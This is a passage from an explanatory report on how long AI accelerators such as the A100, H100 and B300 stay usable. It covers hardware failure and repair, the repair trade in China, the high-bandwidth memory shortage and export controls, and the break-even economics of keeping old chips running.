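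Engineers usually estimate this fatigue with the Coffin–Manson rule, under which the number of cycles a solder joint survives falls roughly with the square of the strain in each cycle. A common qualification test takes packages from −40 to 125 °C and back a thousand times. By this rule, a package that passes should survive about 17,000 swings of 40 °C (1,000 × (165 ÷ 40)²), which would take 47 years at one swing a day but less than two years at one an hour. The estimate is crude because it ignores how fast the temperature changes and how long the chip stays hot, but it suggests that frequent deep swings do far more harm than a daily cycle.

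The same mismatch bends the package. *Floorplet* (2023), a study of how to lay out multi-chip packages, warns that this warping can crack both the chips and the substrate. It gives the vertical displacement at a distance x from the centre as

w(x) = [t × Δα × ΔT ÷ (2λD)] × [x² ÷ 2 − (cosh(kx) − 1) ÷ (k² × cosh(kl))]

Δα is the difference in expansion, ΔT is the change in temperature, and l is the distance from the centre to the edge. The other terms depend on the thickness and stiffness of the layers. If the layers stay the same, doubling the width of the package at least quadruples the displacement at its edge. Above a certain size, ordinary methods can't control this displacement, according to *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025).

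Layers can also separate, for example when moisture or repeated bending loosens the epoxy from the silicon. The solder joints then take more of the strain, and heat may escape less easily.

Newer packages are therefore more exposed, because they have wider interposers, more stacks and more joints. The Blackwell package holds eight stacks and two processor dies, each die as large as the chipmaking equipment can print. Manufacturers change the materials and structure to compensate, so a B200 won't necessarily fail sooner than an A100. The public records don't show whether it does. The four A100s replaced in Delta had stopped booting, which could have been caused by a cracked joint in the package or a failed power component on the board.

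### What a technician can fix

| Failed part | Repairable? | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fan, power supply or cable in the server | Yes | Replace it on site |
| Heat sink, cold plate or thermal paste | Yes | Clean, refill or replace it |
| Connector or power component on the GPU's board | Often | Solder on a new part in a workshop |
| Baseboard that holds the modules | Sometimes | Repair it, or fit one from another server |
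| Processor die, HBM stack, interposer or the joints between them | Almost never | Replace the whole module or card |

A GPU is cooled by a heat sink or, in a liquid-cooled system, by a cold plate, which is a metal block with coolant running through it. The thermal paste beneath either one can dry out or creep away from the hottest area, and a GPU that overheats for this reason may appear to be failing.

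Board faults could account for many "failed" GPUs. The failures on Titan that Min and colleagues studied were typical signs of bad resistors, which a workshop can replace. Oak Ridge often replaced the GPU instead, which made sense because it had spares and a supercomputer to keep running. An owner who couldn't buy another GPU might have repaired many of them. If the board is beyond repair but the package is sound, a skilled workshop can in principle move the package to a healthy board, because the joints between package and board are large enough to rework. However, reheating a big package can warp it, which may ruin it.

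### The repair trade in China

Owners in China have a strong reason to try repairing failed accelerators. The United States banned exports of the A100 and H100 to China in September 2022, and NVIDIA can't legally repair or replace restricted chips there. By July 2025 around a dozen small companies were offering to repair these chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report that relied on unnamed people in the trade.

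One of the companies grew out of a business that had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years. It fixed up to 500 NVIDIA AI chips a month, had a room for 256 servers where it could test repairs under realistic conditions, and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. Another had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them. It said it could fix up to 200 chips a month, for about a tenth of each GPU's original price. The two companies' prices roughly agree for GPUs that originally cost $14,000 to $28,000. At these prices, repair is a good deal for an owner who would otherwise have to buy a smuggled replacement.

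The services included software tests, fan repairs, circuit board work, replacement of broken parts, and diagnosis and repair of GPU memory faults. The memory repairs don't necessarily contradict the claim that nobody can replace an HBM stack. Gaming GPUs have separate memory chips on their boards, which these workshops know how to replace. On an A100 or H100, "memory repair" could mean clearing errors and testing whether the chip can still substitute spare rows, or it could mean swapping the module. The report doesn't give enough detail to tell.

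People in the trade also said that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair. Needing a repair doesn't mean the GPU is dead, and the estimate may be too low because people who repair GPUs see the broken ones. Still, the two companies could together repair up to 700 chips a month, or 8,400 a year. Staff replaced 0.82 percent of Delta's H100s a year, and if GPUs in China failed that rarely, it would take about a million of them to produce that many repairs. More likely, the companies run below their stated capacity, the GPUs need attention far more often than Delta's needed replacing, or both. Many of these chips have run around the clock for years, and some repairs concern a fan or a setting that Delta's staff would not have counted.

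An NVIDIA spokesperson called the use of restricted products without its hardware, software and support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repair trade is evidence against at least the technical part of that claim. The lack of official service makes the chips more expensive to maintain but hasn't stopped them from running.

### Warranties and spares

Outside China, NVIDIA normally replaces a defective GPU if it is under warranty, which usually lasts three years. Server makers sell longer support contracts. Cisco stopped taking orders for its eight-GPU H100 server in July 2025 but will support customers with active contracts until July 2030 (Cisco, 2025). It stopped taking orders for the H200 version in June 2026 and will end support in June 2029, about a year earlier than for the older chip (Cisco, 2026). The end of support is a poor indicator of when the GPUs will fail.

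Cisco gives the tray that holds the eight GPUs its own part number, so customers could once order it without the rest of the server. In its 2025 notice, Cisco named the H200 tray as the replacement for the H100 one. A year later, Cisco stopped selling the H200 tray as well, and it now recommends the B300, in a different server model, to customers who want newer NVIDIA GPUs.

Operators can also buy spares before production ends, but they have to guess how many they will need. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers with eight H100 modules each and wants enough spares for five years. Delta's records imply a true replacement rate for H100s between 0.1 and 3.0 percent a year. The company would need about 40 modules at the low end (8,000 × 0.001 × 5) and 1,200 at the high end (8,000 × 0.03 × 5). At $25,000 per module, the spares would cost between $1 million and $30 million. Large operators could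 narrow that range with their own failure records, but they rarely publish those records or the size of their spare pools.

### Could anyone order new ones?

When NVIDIA discontinues a product, it gives its partners a final chance to order. In *A100 80G End of Life*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone who appears to work for the company said that partners would be able to submit a last forecast and order for the A100. Resellers then pass on the dates. Boston's *End of Life Notice* (2021) gives those for the V100, and the American server maker One Stop Systems gives those for the A100.

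| Product | Last order | Last shipment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 32 GB card | September 2021 | January 2022 | Boston |
| A100 80 GB card and four-GPU board | April 2024 | December 2024 | One Stop Systems |
| H100 eight-GPU server from Cisco | July 2025 | October 2025 | Cisco |
| H200 eight-GPU server from Cisco | June 2026 | September 2026 | Cisco |

The dates for Cisco's servers don't show when NVIDIA stopped making the H100, and NVIDIA doesn't seem to have announced a date. The V100 and the A100 both shipped for about four and a half years after NVIDIA announced them. On the same schedule, H100 shipments would end in late 2026. But unsold new cards can remain available after production ends. In a separate notice, Cisco (2025) offered an 80 GB A100 card until April 2026, 16 months after One Stop Systems' final factory shipment.

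After that, only NVIDIA could practically restart production. It owns the designs, and TSMC would have to make more of the old processor dies. Someone would also have to supply HBM of the right generation, which is a separate problem. The packaging lines are full too. In July 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight". Capacity was still short in September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Monica Chen, 2026).

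Estimates of that capacity differ. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry figures of more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Morgan Stanley expects 130,000 in 2026, 200,000 in 2027 and 260,000 in 2028, according to *Morgan Stanley: AI chip spending to outgrow cloud capital spending in 2028* in the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News. If these are year-end rates and capacity grows steadily, both forecasts imply an average of about 166,000 wafers a month during 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to want 180,000, according to United Daily News's *TSMC to lead advanced packaging in 2027*, so the shortage would continue into 2027.

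A few companies have reserved most of the supply. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, measured by value. NVIDIA alone booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, according to a DIGITIMES report cited in Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. That is 51 to 67 percent of TSMC's output, depending on which capacity estimate is right. In October 2026, NVIDIA announced deals to expand and reserve capacity at Amkor, KYEC and three substrate makers, with some of the expansion running to the end of 2028.

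But the shortage is a weaker obstacle to making spare parts than it looks, because spares would need so few wafers. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that NVIDIA will supply 8.2 million data-centre GPUs in 2026. That is about ten GPUs for each wafer it has booked, and older, smaller packages should fit more to a wafer. A company that replaced 3 percent of 8,000 modules a year would need 240 packages, or at most about 24 wafers, which is less than a thousandth of what TSMC can process in a month. The main difficulty is that NVIDIA and its suppliers would have to keep old materials, settings and test programs ready for such a small batch, when they can sell every newer chip they make. A government or a very large customer could perhaps pay enough to change that, but an ordinary operator could not.

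### Living off donor servers

An operator that can't buy replacements can take them from its own fleet. Consider again the 1,000 servers with eight modules each, and suppose that no new modules are available. When a module fails, technicians replace it with a working one from a server they have chosen to strip. The number of complete servers after T years is then

complete servers = 1,000 × (1 − r)^T

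where r is the annual replacement rate. If the operator doesn't swap modules, a server stays complete only while all eight of its modules work, so the exponent becomes 8T. The table uses three rates: 1 percent, a little above Delta's H100s; 3 percent, about Titan's average; and 9 percent, the rough upper limit from Meta's Llama 3 training run.

| Annual replacement rate | Complete after 5 years, with swaps | Without swaps | Complete after 10 years, with swaps | Without swaps |
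|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 951 | 669 | 904 | 448 |
| 3% | 859 | 296 | 737 | 87 |
| 9% | 624 | 23 | 389 | 1 |

At 3 percent, swapping nearly triples the number of complete servers after five years. The operator would strip about 30 servers in the first year and 141 over all five. It would make sense to start with servers whose baseboards have failed, because their modules can't be used there anyway. Each stripped server also yields fans, power supplies and cables.

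Swapping gathers the working GPUs into complete servers but doesn't increase their number. It matters most for jobs that need all eight GPUs. A server with seven working modules can still run small jobs, like the single-GPU work that made up most of Delta's load. An operator running mostly small jobs could leave most damaged servers as they are and save the labour.

The estimate also depends on a constant failure rate. The donor modules are as old as the ones they replace, so if the fleet reaches a wear-out phase, the spares will too. If the rate were 3 percent for five years and 9 percent for the next five, 536 complete servers would remain after ten years instead of 737. More than half of the fleet would still be running without new parts from NVIDIA.

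Cannibalising servers for parts works best when each replaceable part is small. In a server with eight separate modules, a single failure takes only one module out of service. The GH200 units in Delta join each GPU to a CPU, so a GPU failure can also put a healthy CPU out of service. If NVIDIA keeps combining more hardware into each replaceable unit, operators of its newer machines will salvage less from each donor.

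## What does the shortage of high-bandwidth memory do to older chips?

The shortage doesn't shorten the physical life of accelerators already in service, because they need no new high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Repair shops can't realistically replace an HBM stack in any case, and an operator that strips donor servers for parts gets each module's memory along with it.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes new accelerators more expensive and slower to arrive, so owners have more reason to keep old ones running. Memory makers are also phasing out the kinds of HBM that old designs use, which makes those designs hard to put back into production. However, an old chip's memory stays the same size while the largest models grow, which can limit how long the chip is worth running.

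### Why HBM is scarce

HBM is made from dies of DRAM, the working memory in every computer. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. SK Hynix has about 57 percent of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same production capacity, so making more of one reduces the supply of the other.

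HBM also takes more wafers per bit than other DRAM. The research firm TrendForce, in figures on the price-tracking site DRAMeXchange, puts HBM at 22 percent of the three companies' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but only 9 percent of all DRAM bits. A wafer of HBM therefore yields about 35 percent as many bits as a wafer of other DRAM ((9 ÷ 22) ÷ (91 ÷ 78) ≈ 0.35). TrendForce expects HBM's share of wafers to reach 30 percent by the end of 2027, up from 18 percent at the end of 2025.

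Memory makers may not want to move still more wafers to HBM, because ordinary DRAM has become so profitable. In the first quarter of 2026, 64 GB server memory overtook HBM in revenue per wafer, according to The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027*. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, told reporters in March 2026 that wafer supply trailed demand by more than 20 percent and that adding wafers takes at least four to five years. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung's next big plant and Micron's HBM plant in Hiroshima are both expected to open in 2028.

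Memory makers had allocated much of their 2027 output to buyers by August 2026, according to industry sources cited in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung has committed most of its production through 2029 and is negotiating contracts that run to 2031, according to a Korean newspaper cited in eTeknix's *Samsung Has Reportedly Sold All Its DRAM for 2027*.

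It is uncertain how long the shortage will last. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in August 2026 that it would continue until the end of 2030, according to Eastmoney's *SK Hynix CEO expects memory chip shortage to last until 2030* (2026). TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* reports his earlier remark that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history. It also gives a more cautious estimate from the bank UBS, which expects DRAM to be in short supply until at least the second quarter of 2028.

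Kwak's company, SK Hynix, profits when customers believe his forecasts, because they sign longer contracts at higher prices. Its latest results do show a severe shortage now, with operating profit at about 80 percent of revenue (83.3 ÷ 104.6 trillion won). But Ganglani notes that its shares had lost just over half their value since their mid-year peak because investors fear that spending on AI will slow. The contracts are firmer evidence than the forecasts, and they suggest tight supply through 2028. If demand for AI fell before then, customers with contracts would still receive memory and have a reason to build new accelerators with it, and old chips could quite suddenly lose the protection from replacement that the shortage gives them.

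### Dearer new chips

Buyers still had more bargaining power in May 2025, when NVIDIA began negotiating its HBM purchases for 2026, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* (2025). By December, larger orders for accelerators and a steep rise in ordinary DRAM prices had pushed HBM3e prices up as well.

The increases expected for 2027 are much larger. Samsung has reportedly asked for a price in the middle to upper $4 range per gigabit of HBM4, compared with roughly $1.50 for its current HBM3e. A B300 and a Rubin each hold 288 GB, or 2,304 gigabits, which costs about $3,500 at $1.50 per gigabit and about $10,400 at $4.50. The Tribune stresses that these are asking prices, which Samsung hasn't confirmed. Analysts cited in TrendForce News' *NVIDIA's Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) expected HBM contract prices to rise by more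 than 50 percent in 2027. A month later, TrendForce's researchers forecast a 121 percent rise in the average selling price for that year, which includes the effect of customers moving to newer, more expensive types.

NVIDIA reportedly plans to pass on some of the higher cost of memory by raising the prices of its Blackwell and Rubin servers by more than 15 percent in early 2027, whereas A100 owners paid for their chips' memory years ago.

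Spending on memory could also leave less money for everything else that data centres need. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98 percent in 2026 and by another 50 percent in 2027, with DRAM and flash storage accounting for 47 percent of the total in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $93 on memory, and $297 in 2027, including $202 on memory. Spending on everything else would fall from $105 to $95. A 68 percent share seems very high, since the remainder has to pay for processors, buildings and power equipment. But if the forecast is even roughly right, the cloud companies could spend 50 percent more in 2027 and get little growth in computing power.

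Chipmakers can partly get around the shortage by putting less memory on each accelerator. NVIDIA had planned stacks of twelve HBM4e dies for the Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. Since the third quarter of 2026, it has also been considering stacks of eight dies and the older HBM4, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). The dies for two twelve-high stacks are enough for three eight-high ones, so the same output of memory would supply more accelerators. United Daily News's *HBM supply tight, 2027 price outlook revised up* forecasts that eight-high stacks will cost 10 to 20 percent more per gigabit, because every stack needs a base die, whatever its height. Older chips would compete with more new accelerators, but each new one would have less of an advantage in memory.

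The memory shortage probably helps keep old accelerators in service, but nobody seems to have separated its effect from other reasons to keep them. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* credits power constraints and legacy infrastructure for the A100 contracts that run into 2029, so those contracts alone don't prove that the shortage matters. TSMC's packaging lines are also full, so extra HBM wouldn't automatically become extra GPUs. For personal computers, the research firm Gartner predicted in February 2026 that rising memory prices would lead businesses to keep their machines 15 percent longer and consumers 20 percent longer by the end of the year.

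### When the old memory goes out of production

NVIDIA has used five types of HBM since 2016, from HBM2 to HBM4, and the main gain each time has been speed. A stack's bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second, is the number of data wires times the speed of each wire. Each HBM2e stack on an 80 GB A100 has 1,024 wires that carry about 3.2 gigabits per second each, so the stack delivers about 410 GB per second (1,024 × 3.2 ÷ 8). HBM4 doubles the number of wires to 2,048 and runs them faster.

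An accelerator's processor needs circuits made for its type of memory, so a factory can't put HBM4 on an A100. Sometimes a processor also works with the next type of memory. The H200 is essentially the H100's processor with HBM3e instead of HBM3, so NVIDIA could keep making Hopper modules after HBM3 went out of production. But it never sold an A100 with anything newer than HBM2e.

Memory makers have been leaving HBM2e. Tsai and Li reported in *Samsung reportedly exits HBM2E under Chinese price offensive* that Samsung was scaling back HBM2e to concentrate on HBM3e and HBM4. SamMobile linked the decision to the Chinese memory maker CXMT, which many expected to enter the HBM2e market and undercut Samsung's prices.

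The American chipmaker AMD soon discontinued a product for this reason. Its Versal HBM chips are adaptive chips rather than AI accelerators, and customers can reconfigure their circuits for jobs such as networking and test equipment. They had up to 32 GB of HBM2e in the package. AMD's *Product Discontinuation Notice for Versal HBM Adaptive SoCs* (2025) came out in September, barely two years after the chips went into production. ServeTheHome's *AMD Pivots From HBM to LPDDR5X* explains that all three memory makers were already converting their HBM2e lines to HBM3. AMD took final orders until 30 June 2026.

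On the same day, AMD announced a replacement that uses LPDDR5X, a type of memory common in phones and laptops, and promised to support it for more than 15 years. AMD (2026) cites "HBM's shorter, data-center-driven refresh cycles" as a reason for the change. The replacement delivers up to 288 GB per second, about a third of the old chips' 840 GB per second (TechRadar, *AMD abandons HBM for inferior LPDDR5x*). AMD also plans to sell an older family of adaptive chips, which has no HBM, until 2045.

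A company can keep an old design available longer if it collects enough orders or memory in advance. Intel (2023) announced that it would discontinue two adaptive chips with 16 GB of HBM2 and gave customers until March 2024 to order. It will ship those orders until March 2029, and it warned that prices would rise from 2026. Intel must have the HBM2 in storage or a firm promise of it. It gave no reason for discontinuing the chips and offered no replacement.

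It is unclear whether the HBM shortage also ended production of the A100. The notice from One Stop Systems lists the cause only as "Obsolete / End of Life". Its standard text adds that mass production stops being viable when vital components run short, but the same notice covers the Tesla T4, which has no HBM. NVIDIA may have stopped making the A100 simply because it had a newer chip to sell by then.

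Old designs can return to production. NVIDIA had largely stopped making Hopper chips by early 2026, but in March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was restarting H200 production for customers in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*, the Chinese government had let three companies buy more than 400,000 of them. Making 400,000 H200s would need 56.4 million GB of HBM3e, enough for about 196,000 B300s (400,000 × 141 ÷ 288). *Memory famine compels GPU vendors to re-release 2020 graphics cards* (Liu, 2026) reports the return of the GeForce RTX 3060 and 3050, gaming cards from the same generation as the A100.

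These revivals were possible because the chips use memory that manufacturers still make. The H200 needs the same HBM3e as Blackwell, and the gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory. The H200 also had buyers for hundreds of thousands of units, far more than an A100 revival for spare parts would have. A fleet of 8,000 A100s might need 240 spare modules a year. Each module holds five stacks of eight dies, for a total of 9,600 dies. That is only about 20 wafers, so no maker is likely to convert a line back to HBM2e. Anyone who wanted new A100s in 2030 would need to have stored HBM2e stacks while factories still made them.

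NVIDIA's eight-GPU A100 server also uses DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM, for its CPUs, and Tsai and Li report that Samsung is cutting production of it. This is the only part of the shortage that can directly affect a server already in use. It is a smaller problem, though, because DDR4 comes on modules that plug into the server's main board, so a technician can take replacements from a donor server.

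### How much an old chip can hold

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. The model has about one trillion parameters, most of which Moonshot stores in four bits each, and takes up roughly 600 GB.

An operator can't fill a chip's memory with parameters, because the software needs working space and each conversation needs room too. If 90 percent of the memory is available for parameters, the number of chips needed is

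chips = 600 ÷ (0.9 × memory per chip in GB), rounded up

An operator who wanted to keep the parameters at eight bits each would need about 1,000 GB instead of 600.

Bandwidth limits how fast the model can write. To produce each token, a word or piece of a word, the chips have to read the parameters that the model uses for it. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, which is at least 16 GB at four bits each. If each chip holds a few of the model's layers, the chips work on a conversation one after another, so its speed can't exceed

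tokens per second = bandwidth of one chip ÷ 16 GB

The table applies both formulas to NVIDIA's published memory sizes and bandwidths.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Chips to hold Kimi K2.5 | Speed limit for one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 32 GB | 0.90 TB/s | 21 | 56 tokens/s |
| A100 40 GB | 40 GB | 1.56 TB/s | 17 | 97 tokens/s |
| A100 80 GB | 80 GB | 2.04 TB/s | 9 | 127 tokens/s |
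| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 9 | 209 tokens/s |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 5 | 300 tokens/s |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 3 | 500 tokens/s |

The model needs nine 80 GB A100s or H100s, but a standard server holds eight. If the operator gives 95 percent of the memory to parameters instead, the model fits on eight, with 8 GB to spare across the whole server (8 × 76 − 600). Each token of a conversation takes up about 70 kilobytes in Kimi K2.5 (576 two-byte numbers in each of 61 layers), so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 7 GB, and the server could hold only one. An operator with paying customers would use two servers, and an operator with 40 GB A100s would need three.

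Real speeds are lower than the limits in the table because chips also spend time on arithmetic and on passing data to each other. Splitting every layer across several chips raises the limit, but the chips must exchange results at every layer, which works much better inside one server than between servers. The limits are also for a single conversation, whereas a server handles many at once and can read parameters once for all the conversations that need them. Total output therefore depends on how many conversations fit in memory as well as on bandwidth, and the older chips have little memory or bandwidth.

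Smaller models suit old chips far better. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 30 GB and fits on a single 40 GB A100. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, the A100 can generate at most 52 tokens per second in one conversation (1,555 GB/s of memory bandwidth ÷ 30 GB), several times as fast as most people read. The shortage makes old chips more attractive for small models, because a B300 running one would leave most of its expensive memory unused unless the operator filled it with other jobs.

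### HBM and China

In December 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also restricted supply by requiring a licence to export HBM to China. The rule covers stacks with a bandwidth above 2 GB per second per square millimetre. An HBM2e stack of the type on the 80 GB A100 delivers about 410 GB per second from roughly 110 mm², or about 3.7 GB per second per square millimetre, so the rule covers even that old generation. It also applies to stacks made in South Korea, because their makers use American technology.

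The rule exempts HBM already packaged with a processor, because separate limits cover finished accelerators. The US government has since relaxed those limits. President Trump announced in December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government, and the Bureau published the licensing terms in January 2026. Shipments to China can't exceed half the number sold in the United States, and an outside laboratory has to check each one, Tom's Hardware reports. The new terms don't cover HBM stacks sold separately, so an approved Chinese company can buy the 141 GB of HBM3e inside an H200 but can't freely buy the same memory to use in a Chinese accelerator.

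The shortage matters a good deal to Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of accelerators, because each of its Ascend 910C chips needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung and before export controls took effect, enough for 1.6 million chips. It expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to make around two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 more. These are one firm's estimates of a secretive trade. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use memory of its own design, and if it can make that memory in quantity, the controls will matter less.

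For now, the shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how quickly Chinese companies can replace the A100s and H100s they already have, which is probably part of why they pay to repair them.

SemiAnalysis also described a way around the control. Intermediaries had HBM2e stacks mounted beside a cheap processor that nobody intended to use, so that the package counted as a finished chip. The memory was attached with only a few joints of solder that melts at a low temperature, so buyers in China could remove the stacks and use them in accelerators. Memory can't be recovered this way from an old A100, because its maker never meant the stacks to come off.

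## When is an old chip no longer worth its electricity?

A working A100 costs its owner little to keep running, since it needs only electricity, some staff time and an occasional repair. It stops being worth running when its earnings no longer cover those costs or, at a site short of power, when a newer chip could earn more from the same electricity. In late 2026, an A100 still covers its running costs, but a site short of power could earn more by using the electricity for a newer chip.

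### Two decision rules

When a site has spare power, the operator should keep a chip for as long as it earns more than it costs to run:

U × R > P × E + M

R is the chip's rent per hour, and U is the share of hours in which a customer rents it. P is the site power the chip needs in kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power. E is the price of a kilowatt-hour, and M is the hourly cost of staff, repairs, networking and other running costs. The chip's purchase price doesn't appear because switching the chip off won't recover it.

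At a site that has reached its power cap, the operator can install a new chip only by switching off old ones. An old chip then also has to earn more per kilowatt than its replacement would:

(U × R − P × E − M) ÷ P > (U × R′ − P′ × E − M − K) ÷ P′

R′ and P′ are the new chip's rent and site power. K is its capital cost per hour, which is its purchase price spread over its working life, plus a return for whoever financed it. K is included because the operator hasn't spent that money yet.

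An operator at its power cap should compare chips by profit per unit of power. A chip's electricity cost is P × E, its power draw times the price of electricity, so dividing by P subtracts the same E from both chips' income per unit of power. As long as both chips make money, the operator should therefore make the same choice at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour as at 20. Keeping an old chip running means giving up the income a newer one could have earned from the same power.

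A company that runs its own models can use the same rules, with R as the rent it would otherwise pay for the same work.

### Rents and costs in late 2026

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly rents for 28 November of $2.95 for an H100, $6.88 for an H200, $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. Such figures depend heavily on how rents are measured. In mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 in completed rentals from specialist GPU clouds, but the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius, a specialist cloud, raised its list price to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

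The A100 has fewer public prices. S&P Global Energy has launched daily price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, but not for the A100. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives $1.35 for December 2025, from the price tracker Silicon Data. That is probably slightly low for late 2026 outside China, because the A100 cost more in October 2026 than in January, according to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In eastern China it rented for an average of 6.77 yuan, a little under $1, according to SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026).

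NVIDIA specifies a maximum of 6.5 kW for its eight-GPU A100 server and 10.2 kW for the H100 version, or 0.81 and 1.28 kW per GPU. The GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell B300 GPUs, draws roughly 140 kW, or 1.94 kW per GPU. To account for cooling and power losses, the calculation below uses a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 for the older servers and 1.25 for Blackwell. The Blackwell figure comes from NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*.

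The B300 rack costs up to $6.5 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*, or about $90,300 per GPU. Recovering that price over five years with a 10 percent annual return takes $2.72 an hour per GPU ($90,300 × 0.264 ÷ 8,760).

The remaining inputs are assumptions. Electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, roughly what large industrial users pay in the United States, and other running costs are $0.25 an hour for every chip. Customers rent each chip 80 percent of the time, the average occupancy for A100s between March and September 2026 in Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*. The last assumption, that every chip draws its maximum power around the clock, overstates electricity use.

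| Per GPU | A100 | H100 | B300 in a 72-GPU rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $1.35 | $2.95 | $10.85 |
| Site power | 1.06 kW | 1.66 kW | 2.43 kW |
| Running cost per hour | $0.33 | $0.38 | $0.44 |
| Capital cost per hour | – | – | $2.72 |
| Net earnings per hour | $0.75 | $1.98 | $5.52 |
| Net earnings per hour for each kW | $0.71 | $1.19 | $2.27 |

### With spare power

An operator with spare power should keep its A100s running until their rent falls to $0.42 an hour ((1.06 × 0.08 + 0.25) ÷ 0.8), and its H100s until theirs falls to $0.48. Both chips rent for far more than that. Electricity costs about 6 percent of the A100's rent and less than 5 percent of the H100's, so doubling the electricity price would raise the thresholds only to $0.52 and $0.64. If the operator also leased its data hall, at say $200 a month per kilowatt of server power, it would need rents of about $0.70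 for the A100 and $0.91 for the H100.

The A100's rent would have to fall by 69 percent to reach its threshold, and the H100's by 84 percent. This could happen, since Princeton CITP estimates that the H100's rent fell 70 percent between its peak and late 2025, from more than $8 an hour to around $2.50. But nobody seems to be pricing in another such fall. Ornn's estimated prices for long contracts imply that in the fourth and fifth years from now the A100 will rent for 74 percent of its one-month price and the H100 for 47 percent, or about $1.00 and $1.39 an hour at November's rents.

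The A100 design will be more than 11 years old by the end of that period. Ornn, which sells rental-price data, warns that its estimates are analysts' indications and that nobody is obliged to trade at them.

Owners in China probably face this version of the problem, because export controls make chips scarcer there than electricity. That would explain why SMM found that cheap A100 servers were disappearing from the market in October while the average rent rose.

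### Under a power cap

At a site with no spare power, the B300 earns nearly twice as much per kilowatt as the H100 and more than three times as much as the A100, even after deducting its purchase cost. To be worth keeping, the H100 would have to rent for $5.18 an hour and the A100 for $3.42. If NVIDIA raises rack prices by 15 percent in 2027, as it reportedly plans, the H100's break-even rent falls only to $4.83.

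However, $10.85 is the price of a short rental in a year of shortage, and the operator needs five years of income to pay for the rack. Ornn puts the five-year contract price at 54 percent of the one-month price for the B300, 60 percent for the H100 and 80 percent for the A100. The table applies those percentages to November's rents and sets U to 1, on the assumption that a customer on a five-year contract pays for every hour.

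| Rent per hour | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Short rental, late 2026 | $1.35 | $2.95 |
| Needed with spare power | $0.42 | $0.48 |
| Needed under a power cap | $3.42 | $5.18 |
| Five-year contract | $1.08 | $1.76 |
| Needed under a power cap, five-year contracts | $1.50 | $2.21 |

Replacing the old chips is still more profitable, but only narrowly. A B300 on a five-year contract would rent for about $5.84 an hour and earn $1.10 per kilowatt each hour, compared with $0.83 for the H100 and $0.71 for the A100. If the B300's five-year price fell by 11 percent, it would be worth keeping the H100, and a 16 percent fall would make it worth keeping the A100 too.

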